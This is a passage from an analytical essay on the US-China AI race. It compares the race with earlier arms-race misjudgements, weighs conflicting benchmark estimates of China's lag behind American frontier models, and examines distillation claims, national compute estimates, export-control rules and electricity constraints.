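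Ruhl replied that hindsight makes the earlier decisions look worse than they were. Nobody in the United States could rule out a German bomb in 1941, and a Nazi monopoly on it would have been catastrophic, so he thought the scientists had made the right choice given what they knew. He also asked whether countries overestimate their rivals more often than they underestimate them. Two famous mistakes are too little evidence to tell, especially when they were picked because they were mistakes.

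Belfield largely agreed about the early decisions, but stressed that better information would have been valuable in 1942 and 1957, and that learning the truth in 1944 and 1961 had not stopped either build-up. This exchange led them to write their joint article, as Ruhl recounts in the post introducing it. They write that American scientists were "surely right" to lead the atomic effort in 1942, but ask whether the scientists would have worked so hard on it if they had known that no other country had a serious programme.

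Belfield and Ruhl also borrow the idea of suboptimal arming from the political scientist Charles Glaser, meaning a build-up that is a poor response to the dangers a country faces. They point out that a mistaken sprint is not always suboptimal, because a government may be wrong about its rival and still have acted sensibly on the evidence, as the Americans arguably did in 1942. A government may also understand its rival perfectly and build too much anyway, because of lobbying or because the project is hard to stop. Showing that a country misjudged its rival is therefore not enough to show that it is running an AI race unwisely.

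Some features of AI could make such errors more likely. Belfield and Ruhl cite Missy Cummings, an expert on AI and automation, who warns that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and lead others to waste money chasing it. Software is also harder to count than missiles. But anyone can test the AI models that a rival releases, whereas no American in the 1950s had seen a Soviet ICBM. The greatest uncertainty is about models that developers have not released and what governments plan to do with them.

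Belfield advised checking before starting a sprint, but the companies may have already started. He imagined a programme costing 0.4% of American output, or about $84 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent two and a half times that amount on capital projects, much of it for AI. A government that learned its foreign rival was far behind would still have to decide what to do about an effort that large, as the United States did in 1944 and 1961.

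## Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI, 2025 to 2026

Belfield's advice to check that there really is a race is hard to follow, because estimates of America's lead over China in AI vary so much. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the lead at about 3% in early October 2026. The same week, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told a Harvard audience that it was about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). These estimates could both be right, because the first compares test scores and the second compares dates.

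### Before and after DeepSeek R1

Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reports that some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead of China in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has said that China was two to three years behind until the Chinese company DeepSeek emerged.

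Later measurements suggest that both views exaggerated the American lead. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126, and DeepSeek's R1, released 22 months later, scored 139.

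On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. It was more cost-effective than similar American models. Its release upset stock markets around the world, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

R1 was close to the American frontier but had not reached it. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, at 137 and its o1, from December, at 143. American developers had therefore passed R1's level one to four months before R1 appeared. Raschka, using a different index, puts the lag at 130 days. In mid-2025, Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) put the American lead at less than three months, down from more than a year.

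R1 arguably should not have surprised anyone. DeepSeek's previous model, V3, had already roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 against 95.5 on a composite of tests in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that reasoning models worked, so a forecaster who added the average Chinese lag of seven months would have expected a Chinese equivalent in about April 2025.

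R1 came three months before that, so the trend predicted the model but not quite its timing. The forecaster would also have needed luck to arrive at the seven-month average, which includes models released after R1. R1's low price, which may have alarmed investors most, was harder to foresee because these trends track only capability.

### Kimi K3

By the spring of 2026, published estimates of the gap were hard to reconcile. Stanford University's annual AI Index found the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% for May. The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), found DeepSeek's new V4 Pro about eight months behind.

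Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's "commanding lead" was gone. American leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, but the article said this margin might be gone. Chow wrote that the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks for the first time.

Part of this collapse came from changing the measure. Axios compared CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 with Kimi K3's place in rankings by another evaluator, Arena. Nobody had yet run CAISI's full set of tests on Kimi K3.

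A pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), compared Kimi K3 with American models on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The British and American governments tested Kimi K3's hacking ability, and Shen (2026) reports the scores in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Measure | Kimi K3's result |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's own choice of 35 tests | Beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 |
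| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days behind when Moonshot released the weights |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| Government hacking tests | 32%, against an average of 76% for top American models |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. As scaling01 points out, tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 was good at both. Epoch AI's index also accounts for each test's difficulty. On FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, Kimi K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

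Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

### The autumn of 2026

Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the American lead over China in AI fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, and then to the 3% it reported in October. The June figure appears in The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, and the October figure in *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). The figures seem to belong to one series, since both articles name the same analyst, Robert Lea, and the same set of tests, LiveBench, and both give 9% for May.

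In October, the best American model on LiveBench scored 83.4. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was in sixth place with 81.1, 2.3 points (2.8%) lower. Lea warned that such rankings change.

Raschka found a wider gap on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index on 3 December. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which is 8% lower. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. This kind of lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, so an estimate made just before a release will differ greatly from one made just after it.

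China is ahead in open-weight models. The best American model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and trailed the frontier by 177 days, about three months more than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro did.

The gap seems to have narrowed since early 2025, though less than the percentages suggest. Britain's AI Security Institute put open-weight models six to ten months behind at the start of 2025 and four to seven months behind more recently, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A steady trend to zero is more doubtful. Dborin's *Prediction* discussed a popular chart of the shrinking gap, and its title named 3 December 2026 as the day a frontier open model would arrive. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

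### Close in percent, far apart in months

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 shows how two models can look nearly equal and still be many months apart. The table compares V4 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on seven of CAISI's nine tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC) | 96% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (SMT) | 99% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
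| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 71% | 32% |

GPT-5.5 averaged 98% on the mathematics tests and GPQA, and DeepSeek V4 averaged 95%, so someone who saw only these results would report a gap of 3 points. On the puzzle, programming and hacking tests, GPT-5.5 averaged 76% and DeepSeek V4 averaged 41%, a gap of 35 points.

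The easy tests hide the difference because no model can score above 100%. CAISI allows for this by estimating how difficult each task is and how capable each model is, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds should be about 14 times better on any given task:

ratio of odds = 10^((1,260 − 800) / 400) ≈ 14

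If DeepSeek V4 has a 95% chance of solving an easy task, GPT-5.5 should have a 99.6% chance. On a hard task that DeepSeek V4 has a 5% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should have about a 43% chance. The same difference in capability produces a gap of about 5 percentage points on the easy task and 38 on the hard one.

CAISI then converted the score into a gap in months by finding the American model closest in capability, OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

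Dividing a gap in points by the average rate of progress can give a misleading number of months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points on its index and by four months. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The figures differ because the frontier moves in jumps, so a model that has just matched the leader can be many points behind a new one within weeks.

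The estimated gap also depends on whether the tests are public, because developers can prepare their models for public tests, even unintentionally. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about as good as two-month-old American models. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, and two of the tests used questions that developers should not have been able to train on. *How far behind are open models?* reports a similar pattern across 17 tests, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

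### Models that nobody outside can use

Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Anthropic's employees could use a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but Anthropic did not launch it until 7 April. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rates about as highly, launched on 9 June.

By 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index. Moonshot had taken just under five months to catch up, counting from the release of Fable 5, or more than eight, counting from the day Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview. Neither figure is exact, because the February version of Mythos Preview may have differed from the later one, and Moonshot may have had its own model for some time before releasing it.

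These figures estimate how long a follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap. Most published estimates are backward-looking and give the age of the American model that the follower has just matched. The two gaps are equal only if both sides improve at the same pace. In July, scaling01 put the backward-looking gap at about five months on Epoch AI's index, but predicted that China would not match Mythos Preview until March 2027, a forward-looking gap of 11 months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's later score suggests that 11 months was too long, though the score comes from a different index.

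### Using AI as well as building it

A country's models can also trail in quality but lead in usage. Over 30 days in September and October 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed more text than any other model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. The total was about 85 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. But cheap models attract high-volume work, and OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

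*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects newsletter, 2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive, automated work. Developers of closed models could pull ahead in other areas by training on feedback from their users. If so, two models with similar test scores might not be equally useful for difficult work.

Heavy use also doesn't guarantee profits. Lea thinks the Chinese AI industry may not make money until 2030, because more than 1,100 language models compete in the domestic market. There seems to be more excess entry in China than among the American frontier developers.

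Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI across its economy. They point out that China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and that DeepSeek's models have reached 260 hospitals. Robot use is weak evidence about language models, and Klaassen and McDonald give no Chinese figure to compare with their estimate that 40% of American and European firms use AI in their work.

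Good, cheap models could still strengthen a country's industrial lead. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models let Chinese factories and logistics networks adopt AI at low cost, which generates real-world data. An American official who looks only at model rankings could therefore overrate the United States' position in AI as a whole.

### What each side believed

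The table compares some dated claims with the nearest measurement. The test of the claim by Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Who and when | Claim about their own side | Measurement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | Test results that put V4 about two months behind | Eight months behind | Placed itself too high |
| Z.ai, June 2026 | GLM-5.2's coding is between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test | Placed itself too high |
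| Moonshot, July 2026 | Kimi K3 is comparable to the best American models | 1.2 to 5.3 months behind, depending on the index | Placed itself too high |
| Zhang Yaqin, October 2026 | China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek | Never more than 14 months behind since 2023 | Placed China too low |
| Jake Sullivan, October 2026 | The United States is about six months ahead | Roughly three to six months | None that is clear |

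All three Chinese developers made their models look better than independent testers found them, but that doesn't show that the developers believed their models were that good. A company that reports the tests its model does well on may just be advertising. Z.ai had investors to impress, since it had listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and was planning a second listing in Shanghai. Moonshot had not hidden the gap, as its own results showed Kimi K3 losing to Claude Fable 5 on most tests.

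CAISI may have an interest too, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used its report on Kimi K3 to announce that the United States "continues to lead in frontier AI". But CAISI took some care to be fair. It reproduced results that DeepSeek and Z.ai had reported, and it gave GLM-5.2 a prompt from Z.ai that raised its mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. British testers also took part in the work on Kimi K3, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) called the model's hacking ability significantly below the frontier.

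Zhang's claim about the years before DeepSeek is the only one in the table that clearly underrates the speaker's own side. He may have believed it, as many Americans did. But he was looking back, and a very large early gap makes the later progress look more impressive. He put the gap since DeepSeek's breakthrough at two to three months, near the low end of the measurements.

Sullivan's estimate holds up fairly well. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 165 days, or a little over five months, behind on 5 October, although newer Chinese models may have been closer. Sullivan had a reason to believe in a solid lead, since he credited it largely to America's access to advanced chips, which his administration had tried to keep from China. Ylli Bajraktari told the same audience that the race was increasingly "neck and neck". He runs a think tank on American technological competitiveness, and its work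 matters more if the lead is in danger.

American company heads and presidents have said a lot about the race but given few estimates that anyone could check. In March 2025, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that whoever won would build "the AI rails for the world". In July, President Trump promised that America would win. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about what DeepSeek might do if it could match the United States, while arguing for limits on chip exports. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*, which collects these remarks, observes that the message about beating China came largely from the industry.

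### Do Western observers overestimate China?

Since 2022, Americans have mostly underestimated Chinese AI, whereas they overestimated Soviet missiles during the missile gap. The experts who thought the United States was three years ahead underestimated China, and so did the investors whom R1 surprised. The prediction that China would need until March 2027 to match Mythos Preview probably erred in the same direction.

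The overestimates of China's progress came just after major releases. In July 2026, the claim that the American lead had shrunk to weeks was defensible on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index but not on Epoch AI's index, and the claim that China had erased the lead was wrong on both. Two weeks later, Chris McGuire, a specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave a more measured account in the council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). He called Kimi K3 probably the most capable Chinese model and compared the government assessment with Moonshot's claims.

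This pattern could result from sensible reasoning with poor information. Between releases, outsiders see little of a Chinese developer's progress and may underestimate it. When a strong new model comes out, they correct the mistake all at once, and may then expect the next surprise to come sooner than it does.

This sample is small and favours surprises, because a Chinese model that performs as expected gets less attention. It also covers only frontier models. Western observers may well have overestimated China in other technologies or at other times, but these estimates don't support a rule that they always do. Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies the competition at the American Enterprise Institute, said that July, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

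### Learning from a rival's answers

Some of China's progress may come from American models. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing this through millions of exchanges, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has also accused Moonshot. Guancha calls such charges groundless. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but it can also see who is using its models.

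If the charge is true, a short lag does not mean the follower is about to overtake the leader. Suppose a Chinese developer would need 12 months to match a new American model by itself, but only four if it can train on that model's answers. The measured gap will be four months. But once the Chinese developer catches up, it has no better model to copy, and its progress depends more on its own slower research.

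Now suppose the American company uses its model privately for six months before releasing it. The Chinese developer can begin copying only at the release, so it is still four months behind the public frontier but ten months behind the company itself. The company also has some control over the gap, because it can delay a release or restrict who uses the model. If the company slowed its research, the Chinese developer would soon have less to learn from and might slow down too.

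Copying might also leave a model with uneven skills. The Decoder sees Kimi K3's weak hacking results as support for the accusations against Moonshot. American companies block many hacking requests to their public models, so a copier may not be able to collect many good answers. But Moonshot might simply have put less effort into hacking. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, trails by six to seven months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models across all skills. Open-weight models therefore seem to lag further in hacking than in other work, and either explanation could account for this.

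Scaling01 looked for signs of copying in how fast developers improved. Since some time between August and October 2025, the leading Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, despite having less computing power. Increasing distillation could explain this, but scaling01 does not consider the faster progress strong evidence of it. The fastest Chinese developers may have been lucky or have trained for the kinds of task in the index. Catching up is also easier than leading, even without copying. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, every rival learned that the approach worked and was worth trying.

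## Shortages of chips, electricity and researchers

In December 2026 the best Chinese model was about three months behind the American frontier, although Chinese developers had far less compute than American ones. Developers in both countries have complained of running short of compute. Factories cannot make enough advanced chips to meet demand, which affects everyone, but Chinese companies are further limited because American law keeps the best chips from them. Electricity and experienced researchers are scarce too, and a developer that struggles to get them has to work out how much its rivals are struggling as well.

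### Losing a fifth, or losing ten units

Suppose one developer has 100 units of compute and another has 20. If both lose 20%, they have 80 and 16 units left, and the ratio is still 5:1. If both lose 10 units, they have 90 and 10 left, and the ratio becomes 9:1. People might call either cut equal, but only the percentage cut leaves the developers' relative position unchanged.

The difference can be converted into time with two assumptions. The first is that progress follows the logarithm of compute, so that every doubling of compute brings the same improvement. The second is that each developer's compute grows fourfold a year. A developer that loses some of its compute then needs this long to get back to where it was:

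delay in years = log(compute before ÷ compute after) ÷ log(4)

| | Developer with 100 units | Developer with 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| Delay if each loses 20% | 1.9 months | 1.9 months |
| Delay if each loses 10 units | 0.9 months | 6 months |

The 20% cut delays both developers by about two months, so neither gains on the other. The 10-unit cut delays the smaller developer by about five months more than the larger one.

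Even a cut of the same percentage can affect the two developers unequally. If the smaller developer's compute only doubles each year, losing 20% sets it back nearly four months. And if nobody can train a competitive model with fewer than 18 units, the same cut leaves the smaller developer unable to compete, while the larger one just slows down.

The formula is better at showing who loses ground than how much ground they lose. It implies that a country with a seventh of its rival's compute should be about 17 months behind, which is much longer than the measured gap between the United States and China. Better algorithms and learning from a rival's models can make up for missing chips, and no developer uses all of its country's compute.

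### How much compute each country has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more than that, and China's share had been falling.

This estimate leaves out smuggled chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* separately estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total compute. Including these chips would raise China's share of the world total to about 8% and give it about 2 million H100 equivalents, compared with the 1.7 million or so that OpenAI alone was using in December 2025.

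ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the amount of compute that China's use of AI requires to estimate the country's total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. A colleague's estimate from chip supply was almost the same. The two analysts did not compare figures until both had finished, though by the article's own account both could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than two thirds of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. That is at least eight times China's share with smuggled chips included, and about 13 times without them. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts American compute at roughly seven times China's in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Ownership only roughly indicates what developers can use, because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad and American cloud companies have customers worldwide.

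The gap between the largest single sites is even wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave very different figures in September 2026, when he said that China had 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46% (Li, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, 2026). These figures cover all kinds of computing, including ordinary servers that are of little use for training a frontier model. An official who relied on them would think that the United States had only about twice China's capacity, and would greatly overestimate China's position in AI.

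Chinese developers don't seem to make this mistake. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that American compute might be ten to a hundred times greater than China's. The lower figure is close to Epoch AI's estimates, but the upper one is far too high. Lin also said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while American companies could put much of theirs into research. OpenAI did use about half of its compute for research in 2025, so he had reason to feel at a disadvantage.

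### When every developer is short of chips

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's and the ones Google designs for itself. If TSMC or the few companies that make the necessary memory fall behind, all the American developers have to wait. Huawei's chips come from Chinese factories, so an earthquake in Taiwan would hold back all the American developers but affect some of their Chinese rivals less.

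In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI could not release GPT-4.5 to all its paying customers at once because it was "out of GPUs", the processors that run AI models. Moonshot had similar trouble in July 2026, when demand for Kimi K3 grew so fast that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026).

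Shen connects Moonshot's shortage to China's difficulties with AI chips, and export controls probably made it worse. But OpenAI had run out of chips too, though it faced no export controls and had more money to spend. Many companies would run short after an unexpectedly popular release, so the pause in subscriptions is weak evidence that Moonshot was at a special disadvantage. The estimates of national compute are much stronger evidence.

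Altman was describing an absolute shortage and did not say that OpenAI had fewer chips than its rivals. Amy Hood's remark that demand exceeded supply at Microsoft also described an absolute shortage. Such statements don't show whether developers are subject to the shared-circumstance effect, in which a common handicap makes each competitor less confident of winning. An executive who says that her company needs more chips may know that its rivals do too.

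Governments can also turn a shared shortage into an unequal one by deciding which customers come first. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse requests to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. It now reviews each application separately (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

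To get a licence, an exporter must certify that there are enough chips in the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes a second condition, that the computing power exported must not exceed half of what goes to customers in the United States. If a manufacturer planned to ship 1,000 units to American customers and 500 to China, and a factory problem cut the American shipments to 800, the Chinese limit would fall to 400. The exporter may also struggle to certify that American supply is sufficient, so Chinese buyers could get nothing while American buyers lose only a fifth of their order.

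### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies could avoid the limits on imports by renting American chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced a rule to stop them from using remote access to get around its restrictions.

Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters of advanced AI chips have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that were already providing this much compute have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

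The threshold for significant compute is 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the calculation is:

one H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

OpenAI used more than 2,000 times that much compute in December 2025, so a Chinese company could not train a frontier model while staying under the threshold. An operator also cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several sites, because the rule counts data centres that work as a single system together.

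The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, but exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. An American developer can therefore build data centres in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

The rule affected Moonshot, which cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia in the same week that the American government announced the rule, as The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports. At the market price in late October, $150 million would have rented about 2,200 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a year.

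Other developers may have gained from Moonshot's loss. Renting a B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), and data centres in Asia have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The timing of this 7% fall fits a drop in Chinese demand, though it could have other causes. If lower Chinese demand did cause it, the constraint on Chinese developers slightly eased the shortage for everyone else, so the shortage is more unequal than the Chinese losses alone suggest.

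### What the controls explain

Chinese developers are right that export controls put them at a special disadvantage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. This may have been true of DeepSeek, which belonged to a successful hedge fund. But Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that a lack of capital holds back Chinese developers too, especially start-ups. Even Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If the United States lifted its controls, Chinese developers could buy better chips, but American companies would still outbid most of them.

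The controls have also been looser in practice than on paper. The American government says Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented foreign ones to help train its models (Ferreira, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, 2026). According to the article, this meant getting around both American controls and China's own controls on importing the chips. Some of the constraint on Chinese developers therefore comes from Beijing.

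Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. They base this partly on trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much Taiwanese server equipment, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first ships them. Not all of this equipment is for AI, but the servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much.

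Smuggling is getting harder. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects. But they point out that under the new rule, Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Anthropic, which wants stricter controls, has published two scenarios for 2028. Democracies have a commanding lead in the first, while China is close to the frontier in the second. Anthropic argues that the first depends on further restricting Chinese developers' access to compute and stopping distillation. It would benefit commercially if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips, but its belief that compute is a major American advantage is in line with the estimates.

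### Moonshot's forecast

People familiar with Moonshot's plans told reporters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. This is the clearest available statement of how a developer expects a constraint to affect its own progress, though it comes from anonymous sources and describes a worst case.

The formula for delays gives a rough check. Losing half of one's compute when it normally grows fourfold a year causes a delay of six months:

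log(2) ÷ log(4) = 0.5 years

The forecast would therefore be reasonable for the next release if about half of Moonshot's compute were overseas. For every later release to take a year as well, Moonshot's compute would have to grow more slowly from then on, which is plausible if the company cannot rent new chips abroad or buy enough at home.

Even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before, slower releases would leave Moonshot further behind on average. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when Moonshot released its weights. Suppose that every major model starts two months behind and that its lag then grows by a month each month. With releases every six months, the lag would rise from two months to eight and average five. With yearly releases, it would rise to 14 months and average eight. Smaller updates between major models would reduce the average lag, and Moonshot released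 Kimi K3.1 Pro less than four months after announcing Kimi K3.

A person familiar with the matter told reporters that Z.ai had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation. The same person said the new rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. The model was already late when the rule took effect, so a Z.ai executive who blamed the rule for the whole delay would be wrong.

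The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* gives a gloomy view of these changes, but Chinese companies are adapting. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4 and said a new design let the 750-billion-parameter model match models three or four times its size. Z.ai has oversold its models before, so independent tests will be more reliable.

China is also building more of its own hardware. A Chinese-made supercomputer in Zhengzhou with 100,000 AI chips could meet 5 to 10% of the country's demand for running AI models, according to *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times. At that rate, 10 to 20 such machines would meet today's demand. But the China Telecom Research Institute predicts that Chinese use of AI will grow about 350-fold between 2026 and 2030, or more than fourfold a year, so new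 machines might not end the shortage.

### Power for chips that have not arrived

Americans complain that a shortage of electricity constrains them more than it does China. In October 2025, OpenAI warned the White House of an "electron gap", noting that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. The complaint is accurate, but the figures exaggerate the difference in usable power because more than four fifths of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which produce much less electricity per gigawatt than a gas or nuclear plant. OpenAI also had a reason to stress the gap, since it was asking the government to help build more power plants.

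Chinese media have taken up the argument. Li's article calls electricity Washington's "shortest stave", after the saying that a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) more cautiously suggests that China's expanding power supply could help it narrow the gap.

Power is useful for AI only if there are chips to run, so a country's compute depends on whichever it has less of:

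compute in use = the smaller of (chips available) and (chips that the power supply can run)

Suppose that the United States has 100 units of chips but only enough power for 90, while China has 15 units of chips and enough power for 60. The United States can use 90 units and China 15. If American power drops to enough for only 80 units, the American advantage shrinks from 6:1 to a little over 5:1. If China instead builds power for another 40 units, it can still use only 15 until it gets more chips.

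Both sides' claims can be partly right, as in this invented example. A power shortage reduces the United States' lead, and China's surplus will matter much more if it can make or buy enough chips. Cheap electricity also makes it easier for China to use Huawei's chips, which need more power than Nvidia's for the same work. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the power figures that the United States is already behind in compute, because China doesn't yet have enough chips to make full use of its surplus.

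The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and that American projects move faster than those in most other countries. But it calls the lead fragile because grid capacity, permits and political opposition are becoming bigger obstacles.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by a count that Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The measures restrict construction in various ways, and they constrain the United States but not China. Their effect on the national lead is harder to judge, because a company that cannot build in one town may be able to build in another.

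Grid limits and local votes are closer to a shared constraint among American developers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that his problem was no longer a shortage of chips but a lack of powered buildings to put them in. Amazon and Google need the same kinds of grid connection. Microsoft's shortage would be evidence that it was losing to them only if their delays were shorter, and Nadella did not claim that they were.

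Restrictions on building data centres do not burden every American company equally. One that already has a large data centre with a power connection can keep using it, while a newcomer must find a town that will accept a new one. The restrictions could therefore improve the relative position of the companies that built first, even as they slow everyone's growth. A developer with enough capacity for the next two years might privately welcome a vote for restrictions that its industry opposed.

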